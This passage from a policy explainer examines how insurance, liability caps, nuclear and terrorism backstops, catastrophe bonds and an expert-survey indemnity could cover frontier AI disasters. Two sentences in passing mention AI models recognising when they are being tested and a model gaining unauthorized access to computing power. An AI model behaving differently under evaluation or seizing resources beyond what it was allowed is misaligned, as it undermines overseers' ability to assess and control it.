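Owners might instead have started hiding leaks, since reporting one now raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a site, regulators require an inspection when a tank closes, and owners who failed to report a leak faced fines of $11,000 a day. But nobody had good data on how many leaks went unreported. Only one of the three states, Michigan, switched, so the study cannot fully rule out some other change there as the cause. Yin and colleagues wanted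 to see the result repeated in the nine states that had since closed their public funds to new claims.

Owners in all three states had cover throughout, so the study compares two kinds of insurance. It shows that risk-based prices work better than flat fees, but it cannot show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been if they had faced lawsuits uninsured. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes a broader case for insurance. It finds that fines after a leak don't work well because small companies can escape them through bankruptcy, and that companies ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk properly.

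In the running example, a similar change in pricing, from a flat premium to one based on care, halves the expected harm from each higher-harm developer, from $18 billion to $9 billion. If the harm fell by only a quarter, as the rate of tank leaks did, the average social cost would be about $7.6 billion, lower than the $9 billion under lawsuits alone but higher than the $7 billion under a uniform care requirement.

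### Car insurance and traffic deaths

Research on car insurance gives some reason to worry about moral hazard. Twenty-two American states had made liability insurance compulsory by 1975, and 45 had by 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used the differences in timing to study US road deaths from 1970 to 1998.

Researchers estimated how many drivers bought insurance because of new laws, and whether traffic deaths rose as a result. They could not simply compare places with many and few insured drivers, because dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance. The laws lowered the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2% more deaths.

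Together, these figures imply that making insurance compulsory should increase deaths by about 5%. But Cohen and Dehejia's direct estimates of the laws' effect on deaths were unclear. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that newly insured drivers became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. The two calculations may also cover different years, because the data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. Either way, the size of the effect is much less certain than the 2% figure suggests.

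*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, adds some support, finding higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. Other evidence is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia found that "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents they cause, increased deaths by about 6%, but Trout cites a review that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents under such laws.

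If compulsory insurance did make drivers less careful, a likely reason is that insurers could not see how they drove. Drivers with few assets had some reason to fear a lawsuit, and insurance removed much of that fear without giving them another reason to take care. Full cover at a flat price has the same effect in the running example. Insurers can now monitor drivers electronically, and Trout cites a study of drivers who agreed to this in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. But they had volunteered, so drivers who were forced to accept monitoring might respond differently.

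### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts about AI insurance on the record of cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data loss. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades but, Schwarcz and Wolff conclude, have done little to make their customers more secure.

One problem was that insurers lacked data. American companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which they often kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. So insurers at first covered mainly data breaches. They later built up their own records of claims, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and they had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

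Insurers also rarely inspected their customers' systems. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. Since they couldn't measure security well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences might pay no less. Insurers could have checked more thoroughly, but they feared losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

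Even after paying a claim for a cyberattack, an insurer might never learn which safeguards had been in place, because the lawyers it supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record. Many insurers required firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which worked best.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with many AI systems, partly because victims and their insurers may never learn that an attacker used AI. They are more optimistic about self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be common enough for insurers to predict. For most other AI risks, they would start by requiring companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

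They explain why cyber insurers struggled, but they don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Their evidence therefore leaves open whether insurance made companies less secure, made them slightly more secure or had no effect. Trout cites comparable findings from other kinds of liability insurance. For instance, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits, and insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct.

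Advocates of AI insurance accept much of this criticism. Trout considers hiding evidence the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, which is one reason he favours strict liability. He also finds that insurers work much harder to reduce losses for large companies than for consumers and small businesses. An insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to inspect them all, but it could inspect a handful of frontier developers. This is a good answer to the criticism of questionnaires, but it doesn't provide the missing data.

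In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI that also responds to Schwarcz and Wolff, an author who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company points to start-ups that help insurers price AI risk. These start-ups could supply expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they would have to sell their services to insurers whose customers dislike intrusive checks.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable to cyber insurance, crediting insurers' worries in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. If so, insurers helped reduce risk even without knowing exactly by how much. But companies might have adopted it anyway as attacks became more common. A better test would compare companies whose insurers required it with similar companies whose insurers did not.

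### Boiler inspections and crash tests

Advocates also cite older successes. Trout and colleagues credit Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis by rewarding safer buildings. In the nineteenth century, insurers began inspecting steam boilers for cracks and corrosion before covering them. Boiler explosions later became much rarer, but manufacturers were also using better steel, and engineers and governments were introducing safety codes.

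Car insurers have had some success by influencing how cars are designed as well as how customers behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes crash ratings that help buyers choose safer cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. Insurers also lobbied the American government to require air bags. Cars have become much safer, but seat-belt laws, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving also reduced deaths.

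These histories are good evidence that insurers will sometimes pay for inspections and research, but only weak evidence of how much harm insurers prevented, because they have no comparison group and advocates choose the industries where things went well. The studies of wells and fuel tanks deserve more weight.

### What separates success from failure

Several differences between these industries help explain the results:

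| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent losses | Thousands of fuel-tank leaks, but few reported cyberattacks | Yes for small failures, no for catastrophes |
| Visible precautions | Easy to check a tank's age, hard to check a company's cybersecurity | Partly |
| Stable technology | Steel tanks rust slowly, but hackers change their methods | No |
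| Few insurers | Competition discouraged thorough checks in cyber insurance | Not yet, but a mandate could be designed to achieve it |
| Cover that is large compared with the harm | More than enough for a typical tank leak, too little for Texas wells | Not for catastrophes |

Insurers can check their prices against losses that happen often. An insurer of AI risk could do this for faulty code or bad advice, but not for disasters that have never happened. It would have to estimate those from tests and models of how an accident might unfold. Insurers already use such models for hurricanes and terrorism, but they struggle to price dangers nobody has thought of. Harm that appears long after its cause is also hard to price. Insurers of companies that used asbestos received huge claims decades after workers had breathed in the dust, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

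An inspector can easily check some of a frontier developer's precautions, such as who has access to a model and whether the developer can shut it down quickly. It is much harder to check whether the model will behave as intended, because leading models can often recognise when they are being tested. A better test score may therefore not prevent a disaster in the way that replacing an old fuel tank prevents leaks.

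Of these conditions, stable technology is the one frontier AI is furthest from meeting. Tank insurers could rely on decades of experience with rust, whereas an AI developer can release a model with new abilities months after its insurer assessed the last one. More frequent inspections would help, but the insurer would still have little experience of each model. The law would also need to be fairly stable. Trout notes that insurers cannot price liability or invest confidently in safety if they don't know what courts will make their customers pay for. Courts have not yet settled this for AI.

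Insurance does not always need a small number of insurers to reduce harm. Several companies sold tank insurance on similar terms in Michigan, and leaks still fell, because a tank's age and construction are cheap to check and hard to dispute. The number of insurers matters more when inspections are expensive or customers resist them. Both conditions are likely with frontier AI, which supports Trout's proposal for one specialised insurer.

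Having enough cover may be the hardest condition to meet. Fuel tank owners had to hold at least $1 million of cover per leak, and the average clean-up cost about $125,000, so the insurer had to pay for nearly all the damage from a typical leak. By contrast, $500 million of cover would pay for less than a thousandth of the damage from a $900 billion AI disaster.

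## Losses beyond what private insurers will cover

Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from businesses' existing policies, and so far they sell little to replace that coverage. More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

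### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most of the requests use Verisk's standard wording for generative AI, which became available in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under Berkley's wording, a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

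Some insurers that have permission to exclude AI may never do so. AIG says it has no current plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a step backwards and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, Hindustan Times reported. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now carry is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Businesses cannot be sure that such a policy will pay. In February 2026, for example, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

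Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Armilla AI sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, while Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That would pay 3% of a $10 billion claim and 0.3% of a $100 billion one, and the largest developers could face claims of either size.

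Developers also use contracts to leave losses with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some copyright claims. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models may therefore bear most of the cost of a failure, and its own insurance may exclude losses caused by AI. Injured third parties can still sue the developer because they never agreed to its terms.

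Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right about losses from bad advice and data leaks. Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers lack the data to price them and the capital to pay for them.

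### Missing history and simultaneous claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the few AI losses so far vary too widely in size to be much help. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, can partly replace the missing history with tests. Trout and colleagues suggest starting with an AI system's test results and how much the customer uses it. Suppose an AI agent handles a million customer requests a year, tests show two harmful errors per 100,000 requests, and each error costs $5,000 on average. The expected loss is then 20 errors × $5,000, or $100,000 a year. The underwriter then adjusts the price for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry. Munich Re similarly agrees on a target error rate with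 the customer and pays if the system performs worse.

Nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes in this way, but an underwriter can break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a model, a 20% chance of then disabling its safeguards and a 5% chance of then causing a disaster, the probability of disaster is 0.1%. But if each estimate should have been twice as high, the true probability is 0.8%, and the insurer has charged an eighth of the right price.

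Insurers have priced a new danger with little data before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, and largely credit the insurers' inspections and engineering staff. This precedent is encouraging, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models, and AI underwriters may be unable to examine the most dangerous models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that restricted access and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to CSIS.

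The second obstacle is that one fault can cause many claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million claim, can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, it would receive more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years, so $200 million would nearly always be enough. If all the customers use the same model and every claim comes from the same fault, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If investors want a 5% annual return for putting $10 billion at risk, premiums must rise by $500 million a year, which is five times the expected cost of claims.

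Real AI risks fall somewhere between these two cases. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a fault in one could affect thousands of policyholders. Many businesses keep a second supplier's model as a backup. A backup helps during an outage, but it helps less when the first model has already given thousands of patients bad advice. A single court ruling could also increase the liability of every AI company an insurer covers.

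Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. These exclusions can be hard to apply because, without detailed logs, nobody may be able to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

### Dividing a large loss into layers

When a loss is too large for one insurer, several parties can divide it into layers. The developer pays the first part, called its retention, and private insurers pay the next. An industry pool and then the government can cover what remains, each up to a limit.

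Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cope, with some strain, with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. That estimate is for the whole market and far exceeds the coverage insurers now sell to any one developer. The following split of a $900 billion disaster, the larger of the two in the running example, therefore makes generous assumptions about private coverage. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

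| Layer | Pays | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assets | 100 | 100 |
| Private insurance | 20 | 120 |
| Industry pool | 30 | 150 |
| Left for the government or the victims | 750 | 900 |

Five-sixths of the loss, or $750 billion, remains uncovered. Doubling the private insurance from $20 billion to $40 billion would reduce the gap only to $730 billion. If insurers instead stopped at $500 million, as Trout expects, the gap would grow to $769.5 billion.

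Only the first two layers give the developer a reason to take care. The pool mostly pays with other companies' money, and government cover costs the developer nothing unless the government charges for it. Adding the pool and government cover would help victims, but the average social cost in the example would stay at about 8.5, as with private cover of 20 alone.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has used layers of coverage to pay for nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price electricity companies could afford, so Congress limited the companies' liability to encourage investment. It has since extended the Act until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

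| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Assessments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion in total |
| Further relief | Whatever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the primary cover. The limit on this cover applies to the whole life of a site, so payments for one accident reduce what is left for any later accident. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, or 0.3% of the limit, compared with the 6–10% that Trout expects for AI.

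If a nuclear accident causes $5 billion of damage, the insurers pay the first $500 million and reactor owners divide the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. Every large reactor owes an equal share (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the owner of the safest plant in the country pays as much per reactor as the company that caused the accident.

The owners' liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to "thoroughly review" any accident whose damage exceeds that limit and to take whatever action is necessary, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the scheme's third layer, but Congress has not committed to any particular amount.

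The scheme worked quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, roughly half of the primary cover then available, so the accident did not test the assessments on other reactors.

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover for people near a reactor. Insurers now want to exclude AI as well, and they are starting to do so before anything comparable exists to replace that cover.

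### What nuclear insurers did for safety

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that nuclear insurance improved safety as well as paying claims. American Nuclear Insurers employs specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the owners. It has no competitor for this liability cover, so it can be strict without risking the loss of customers.

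The plant owners' mutual insures the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, and the mutual is the only company that sells this cover. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

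That episode is good evidence that an industry body can discipline its members, but weaker evidence that insurance improves safety. The institute's power also came from the NRC and from the industry's fear that another accident would turn the public against it. Nobody has separated the insurers' effect on safety from that of federal regulation, which the studies of oil wells and fuel tanks tried to do. The equal assessments may encourage owners to watch one another, but they don't directly reward an owner for running a safer plant.

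### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

The cap is arguably a subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for protection against damages above it. How much this protection is worth depends on how bad an accident could be. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, a large release of radiation caused losses of more than $240 billion. The $16.3 billion available under the Act would cover less than 7% of that.

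Suppose each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance a year of causing a $240 billion loss. The expected uncovered loss would be about $2.2 million a year per reactor, twice the average premium for a site with one reactor. The probability is invented, but the example shows that even a very unlikely accident can make the cap valuable.

Trout and colleagues point out that the nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest net income, so taxpayers have not lost money so far. But this doesn't show that owners paid a fair price for the risk, because a scheme that insures against a rare disaster will usually make money until the disaster happens.

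A better defence is that victims lose less from the cap than it seems. Even without it, an owner with $10 billion could not pay $240 billion. Because the whole industry pays the assessments, victims may receive more under the Act than they would by suing a single owner. But this is a stronger argument for the pool than for the cap, since Congress could keep the assessments and also let victims claim whatever assets the responsible company has left.

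### The nuclear scheme as a model for AI

In the same 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable, up to a legal cap, whether or not they were careful. Victims could sue only the developers, so a single disaster would not produce claims against many of an insurer's customers.

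Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make it pay for more of the risk than it does now. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

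The level of the cap makes a large difference in the running example. If Congress copied the nuclear scheme closely and capped liability at 50, insurers would cover the first 20 at premiums that reflected each developer's care, and eight developers would share the next 30 equally. A developer's own disaster would cost it 20 through its premiums and 3.75 through its share of the pool, a total of 23.75. The first dollar of care would save it only 95 cents, so it would spend nothing on care.

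| Rule | Care by higher-harm developers | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone, no cap | 1 | 9 |
| Cap of 50, shared as above | 0 | 16 |
| Cap of 200, with full cover priced on care | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| No cap, with full cover priced on care | 5 | 6 |

A liability cap of 50 is worse than lawsuits alone because it protects assets that the developer could otherwise lose. Nuclear reactor owners also have a liability cap, but they cannot neglect safety altogether because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut them down. An AI scheme with a low cap would need a similar regulator.

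A cap of 200 improves on lawsuits alone, as Trout expects. But removing the cap almost triples the care that higher-harm developers take, which contradicts his view that higher limits would add little. In the example, further spending on care keeps reducing the risk, while Trout assumes it soon stops helping. There is little evidence about which assumption is more accurate for frontier AI. Either way, a cap of 200 would require much more cover than private insurers are willing to sell.

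CSIS identifies another weakness in the comparison with nuclear power. One federal agency monitors the roughly one hundred American reactors, and an accident happens at a known place. A faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses that have no common regulator, which makes it hard to define which losses belong to a single catastrophe. This objection matters less for identifying who should pay, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor owners.

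Because there are few AI developers, each would have to pay far more into a shared pool than each reactor does. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and $150 billion each to cover the $750 billion left over in the layered example. As in a mutual, a flaw shared by several members could also bankrupt them together.

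Letting victims sue only one party also suits nuclear reactors better than AI, because someone other than the developer may download a published model, remove its safeguards and use it recklessly. Trout would make the developer that party, arguing that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. But victims could then not sue a business that made a model more dangerous. The law could still deter such businesses to some extent by letting the developer recover its costs from them.

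### Terrorism reinsurance

In another American scheme, created by the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares losses with insurers. Congress passed the act because insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines and builders whose loans required terrorism cover could not get it, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects.

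Under the Act, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government then pays most of the remaining losses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). For example, if the government paid 80% of losses above the deductible, an insurer with $11 billion of claims and a $1 billion deductible would pay $3 billion and the government would pay $8 billion. If industry-wide losses are below a set amount, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

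This spreads the cost widely but does little to reward care. The government charges nothing in advance, and the later surcharge falls on businesses in general, however well they protected themselves. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The deductible still gives insurers some reason to check their customers, but they have less reason to do so for losses that the government will mostly pay.

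The problem would probably be worse for AI. Terrorism insurance mainly covers the victims of an attack, who did not cause it and have limited ability to prevent it. A frontier developer chooses which models to train and how to secure them, so protecting it from the cost of a disaster could increase the risk much more.

The main argument for such a scheme is that a sudden loss of insurance can make a disaster more expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that September 11 cost the American economy about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from direct loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to public fear, but think insurers' retreat made it worse. A government promise could keep businesses insured after an AI disaster even if it did nothing to prevent one.

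Congress may not create a government backstop until a widespread AI failure has happened. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers a backstop politically unlikely in the near term because no such failure has yet created pressure for one. It predicts that insurers will instead set lower limits for AI losses and exclude failures by model providers, while some industries that depend on AI may set up their own insurance pools.

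### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also transfer some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay a high return, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that a separate company hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors every year, and the company would release the investors' money to cover claims after an AI catastrophe.

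The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want extra compensation of four to six times that expected loss. The developer would therefore pay 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10–14% of the investors' money each year. If five developers each spent about $10 million a year, together they could buy $350–500 million of cover. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is less than 1% of a $900 billion loss.

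The bonds could encourage developers to take more care, because each developer's payments would depend partly on an independent safety score. However, a developer paying $10 million a year could save at most that much each year by improving its score. The savings might fund some extra testing, but they would not be a strong enough incentive to spend another $1 billion on security. The score would also depend on the same imperfect tests as other schemes. If it measured safety badly, the bonds would spread the cost of losses among developers without rewarding care.

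The event that releases the money is difficult to define. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of computing power, would allow faster payment, but the event might cause little harm, or a disaster might happen without it. The money could also be released when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but then one developer's carelessness could trigger another's bond.

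Investors may be reluctant to buy catastrophe bonds that cover AI risk. A hurricane has little effect on most share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that weak demand might be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. It might equally mean that investors don't understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

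### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) explains how joint liability for unpaid damages could work. The company that caused a catastrophe would normally have to use up its own assets first. The other frontier developers would then cover the remaining damages, with the riskier companies paying more. American states already have similar funds that pay customers when an insurance company fails.

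The scheme would not create much new moral hazard, because the responsible company would still lose everything first. It would also not give that company a new reason to take care, since the company would have nothing more to lose. Any improvement would have to come from its rivals, who would want to check its safety and could agree on testing, audits or shared research.

In the running example, eight developers have combined assets of 800. If they cannot observe one another's precautions, higher-harm developers still spend only 1 on care, and the average social cost stays at 9. If they can observe and enforce care perfectly, they want each higher-harm developer to act as if its disaster would cost 800. Each then spends about 4.7 on care, and the average social cost falls to 6.0, almost the lowest possible. The benefit therefore depends on how well competitors can monitor one another. A $900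 billion disaster would still bankrupt all eight and leave $100 billion unpaid.

As in a mutual, rivals would have the expertise to inspect one another. But developers will be reluctant to show competitors their trade secrets, and they could use safety agreements to slow down a rival. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption, which would make useful cooperation easier but might also make it easier to use agreements against rivals. A shared industry insurer could inspect each company's models without giving its rivals direct access to them.

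Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to each developer's risk, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are fairly easy to check. But like a premium based on size, the formula would restrain activity more than it rewarded care, unless it also included the results of tests or inspections.

Friedman also considers making the other companies pay before the responsible company goes bankrupt, for instance if it is close to an important safety discovery. The money could be a loan that the company repays later. This might preserve useful research, but almost any developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and expecting a rescue would make it less afraid of failure.

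### Estimating losses in advance

Each year, as part of the terrorism programme, insurers estimate their own losses in a disaster scenario and how much the government would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues would extend this exercise to AI disasters. Modelling connected with the terrorism programme also produced the $240 billion estimate for an attack on nuclear plants.

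Participation has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year. Trout and colleagues suggest an even simpler first step, which is for the Treasury to make one of its existing scenarios a terrorist attack that uses AI.

Such an exercise could help the government decide how much insurance to require, and it might reveal precautions that nobody had considered. It would not reward care or pay anyone's losses. It also estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and insurers need both to set a premium. If insurers all agreed that a disaster would cost $900 billion, the fair premium for full cover would be $9 billion a year at an annual probability of 1% and $36 billion at 4%. The estimates would also be less reliable for disasters that spread across many countries or set off further disasters.

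### The CSIS plan

CSIS combines several of these ideas in four recommendations. The first is a federal database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents confidentially, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones by law. The second is a working group of state and federal officials to review the new exclusions, identify gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. The third is a federal backstop for catastrophes, built in layers like the nuclear scheme. The fourth is to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and develop standards for them to use.

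Most of these measures would make it easier for insurers to reward careful customers. Insurers could learn from a database which failures are common, and from a verifier which customers had taken precautions against them. They could then offer those customers lower prices. The plan would help less with catastrophes, because insurers can learn little about them from reports of small incidents. CSIS is also more concerned with making AI insurable, so that businesses will adopt it, than with making frontier developers safer. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, funded the paper.

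The working group could keep businesses from being surprised by gaps in their cover, though it would not reward care directly. A business that knows its policy excludes AI can buy other cover or use AI more cautiously. CSIS cites a similar order from Lloyd's of London, which from 2020 made its insurers state whether each policy covered cyber losses.

CSIS would prepare the backstop now but set its size only after collecting better data on losses. It wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides that one has happened. The drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over whether their exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could leave victims waiting through similar disputes.

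CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. That may be true for the federal budget, but a developer or insurer that expects the government to pay for the largest losses has less reason to prevent them, even if the backstop never pays out. CSIS tries to limit this effect by making developers and insurers pay first, but once a disaster had used up their share, they would still have no financial reason to stop it growing.

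## A public indemnity priced by expert survey

A government that promises to pay for the largest AI disasters could charge developers for that promise in advance. Trout proposed this in 2024 as the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would pay higher fees for training runs that experts judged more dangerous. The proposal is a short workshop paper and leaves many details open.

### How the programme would work

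Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of "effective compute" would have to join. Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by an efficiency factor, which a government agency would estimate. If training methods became five times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations would count as 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold would therefore account for better algorithms, as long as the agency estimated the efficiency factor correctly.

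The developer would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would take over the developer's liability for a disaster. An accurate fee would equal the probability of each kind of disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all kinds. Suppose a run carries a 0.5% chance of a $200 billion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion pandemic. The fee would be $1 billion for the cyberattack plus $2 billion for the pandemic, or $3 billion in total.

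A government agency would estimate the harm, and Trout suggests the Department of Homeland Security. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of experts inside and outside the industry. Developers would have to answer it too, and any that skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey.

Trout expects this to cost less than having officials inspect every developer. It could also be more secure, since a developer would report how dangerous it thinks a model is without revealing how the model works. The fees would pay for public-interest AI programmes, including safety research. Trout would also give the scheme an expiry date, or make developers take back more of the responsibility as they became able to bear it.

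### How it differs from insurance, a liability cap and a tax

An insurer's premium reflects harm only up to the policy limit, but a government can borrow and tax, so it can charge for all of a $900 billion disaster. However, an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Under Trout's scheme, neither the officials who run the survey nor the experts who answer it would lose anything if a disaster proved them wrong.

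A liability cap, like the one for nuclear accidents, frees companies from paying damages above a limit without charging them for that protection. An indemnity is fairer to the public if its fee accurately reflects the risk. If the fee is too low, the shortfall is a subsidy, just as a cap can be.

Trout says his fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to other people. An ordinary tax would leave developers open to lawsuits, so a developer would pay twice for the part of the harm that its own assets could cover. In the running example, combining an accurate tax with lawsuits that always succeed gives an average social cost of about 6.2. This is slightly above the ideal of 6 because developers spend a little too much on care. Since the difference is small, the indemnity's main advantage over a tax is that victims get paid.

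### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Experts who forecast a global catastrophe can't be rewarded in the usual way, by waiting to see who was right. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that they can't expect a reward after such a disaster. They gain from being right only if it doesn't happen, so their safest answer is that the risk is zero.

Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores the answers by comparing them with one another, so it can pay respondents as soon as the survey closes. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give a formula for the score, which in slightly different notation is:

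score = ln(sⱼ / gⱼ) + α Σₖ sₖ ln(eₖ / sₖ)

Here j is the answer the respondent chose, sⱼ is the share of all respondents who chose it, and gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The respondent's own prediction of the share choosing answer k is eₖ, and the sum covers all possible answers. The weight α determines how much the predictions count.

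The term ln(sⱼ / gⱼ) rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The sum is zero for someone who predicted every share correctly and negative for everyone else.

Suppose the survey asks whether the risk of a disaster is above or below 1%. Everyone predicts that 25% will answer "above", but 40% do. Answering "above" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = ln(1.6) = 0.47, and answering "below" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = ln(0.8) = −0.22. If α is 1, everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.42 and −0.28. For every 100 respondents, 40 gain 0.42 each and 60 lose 0.28 each, which adds up to zero, as the scores always do when α is 1.

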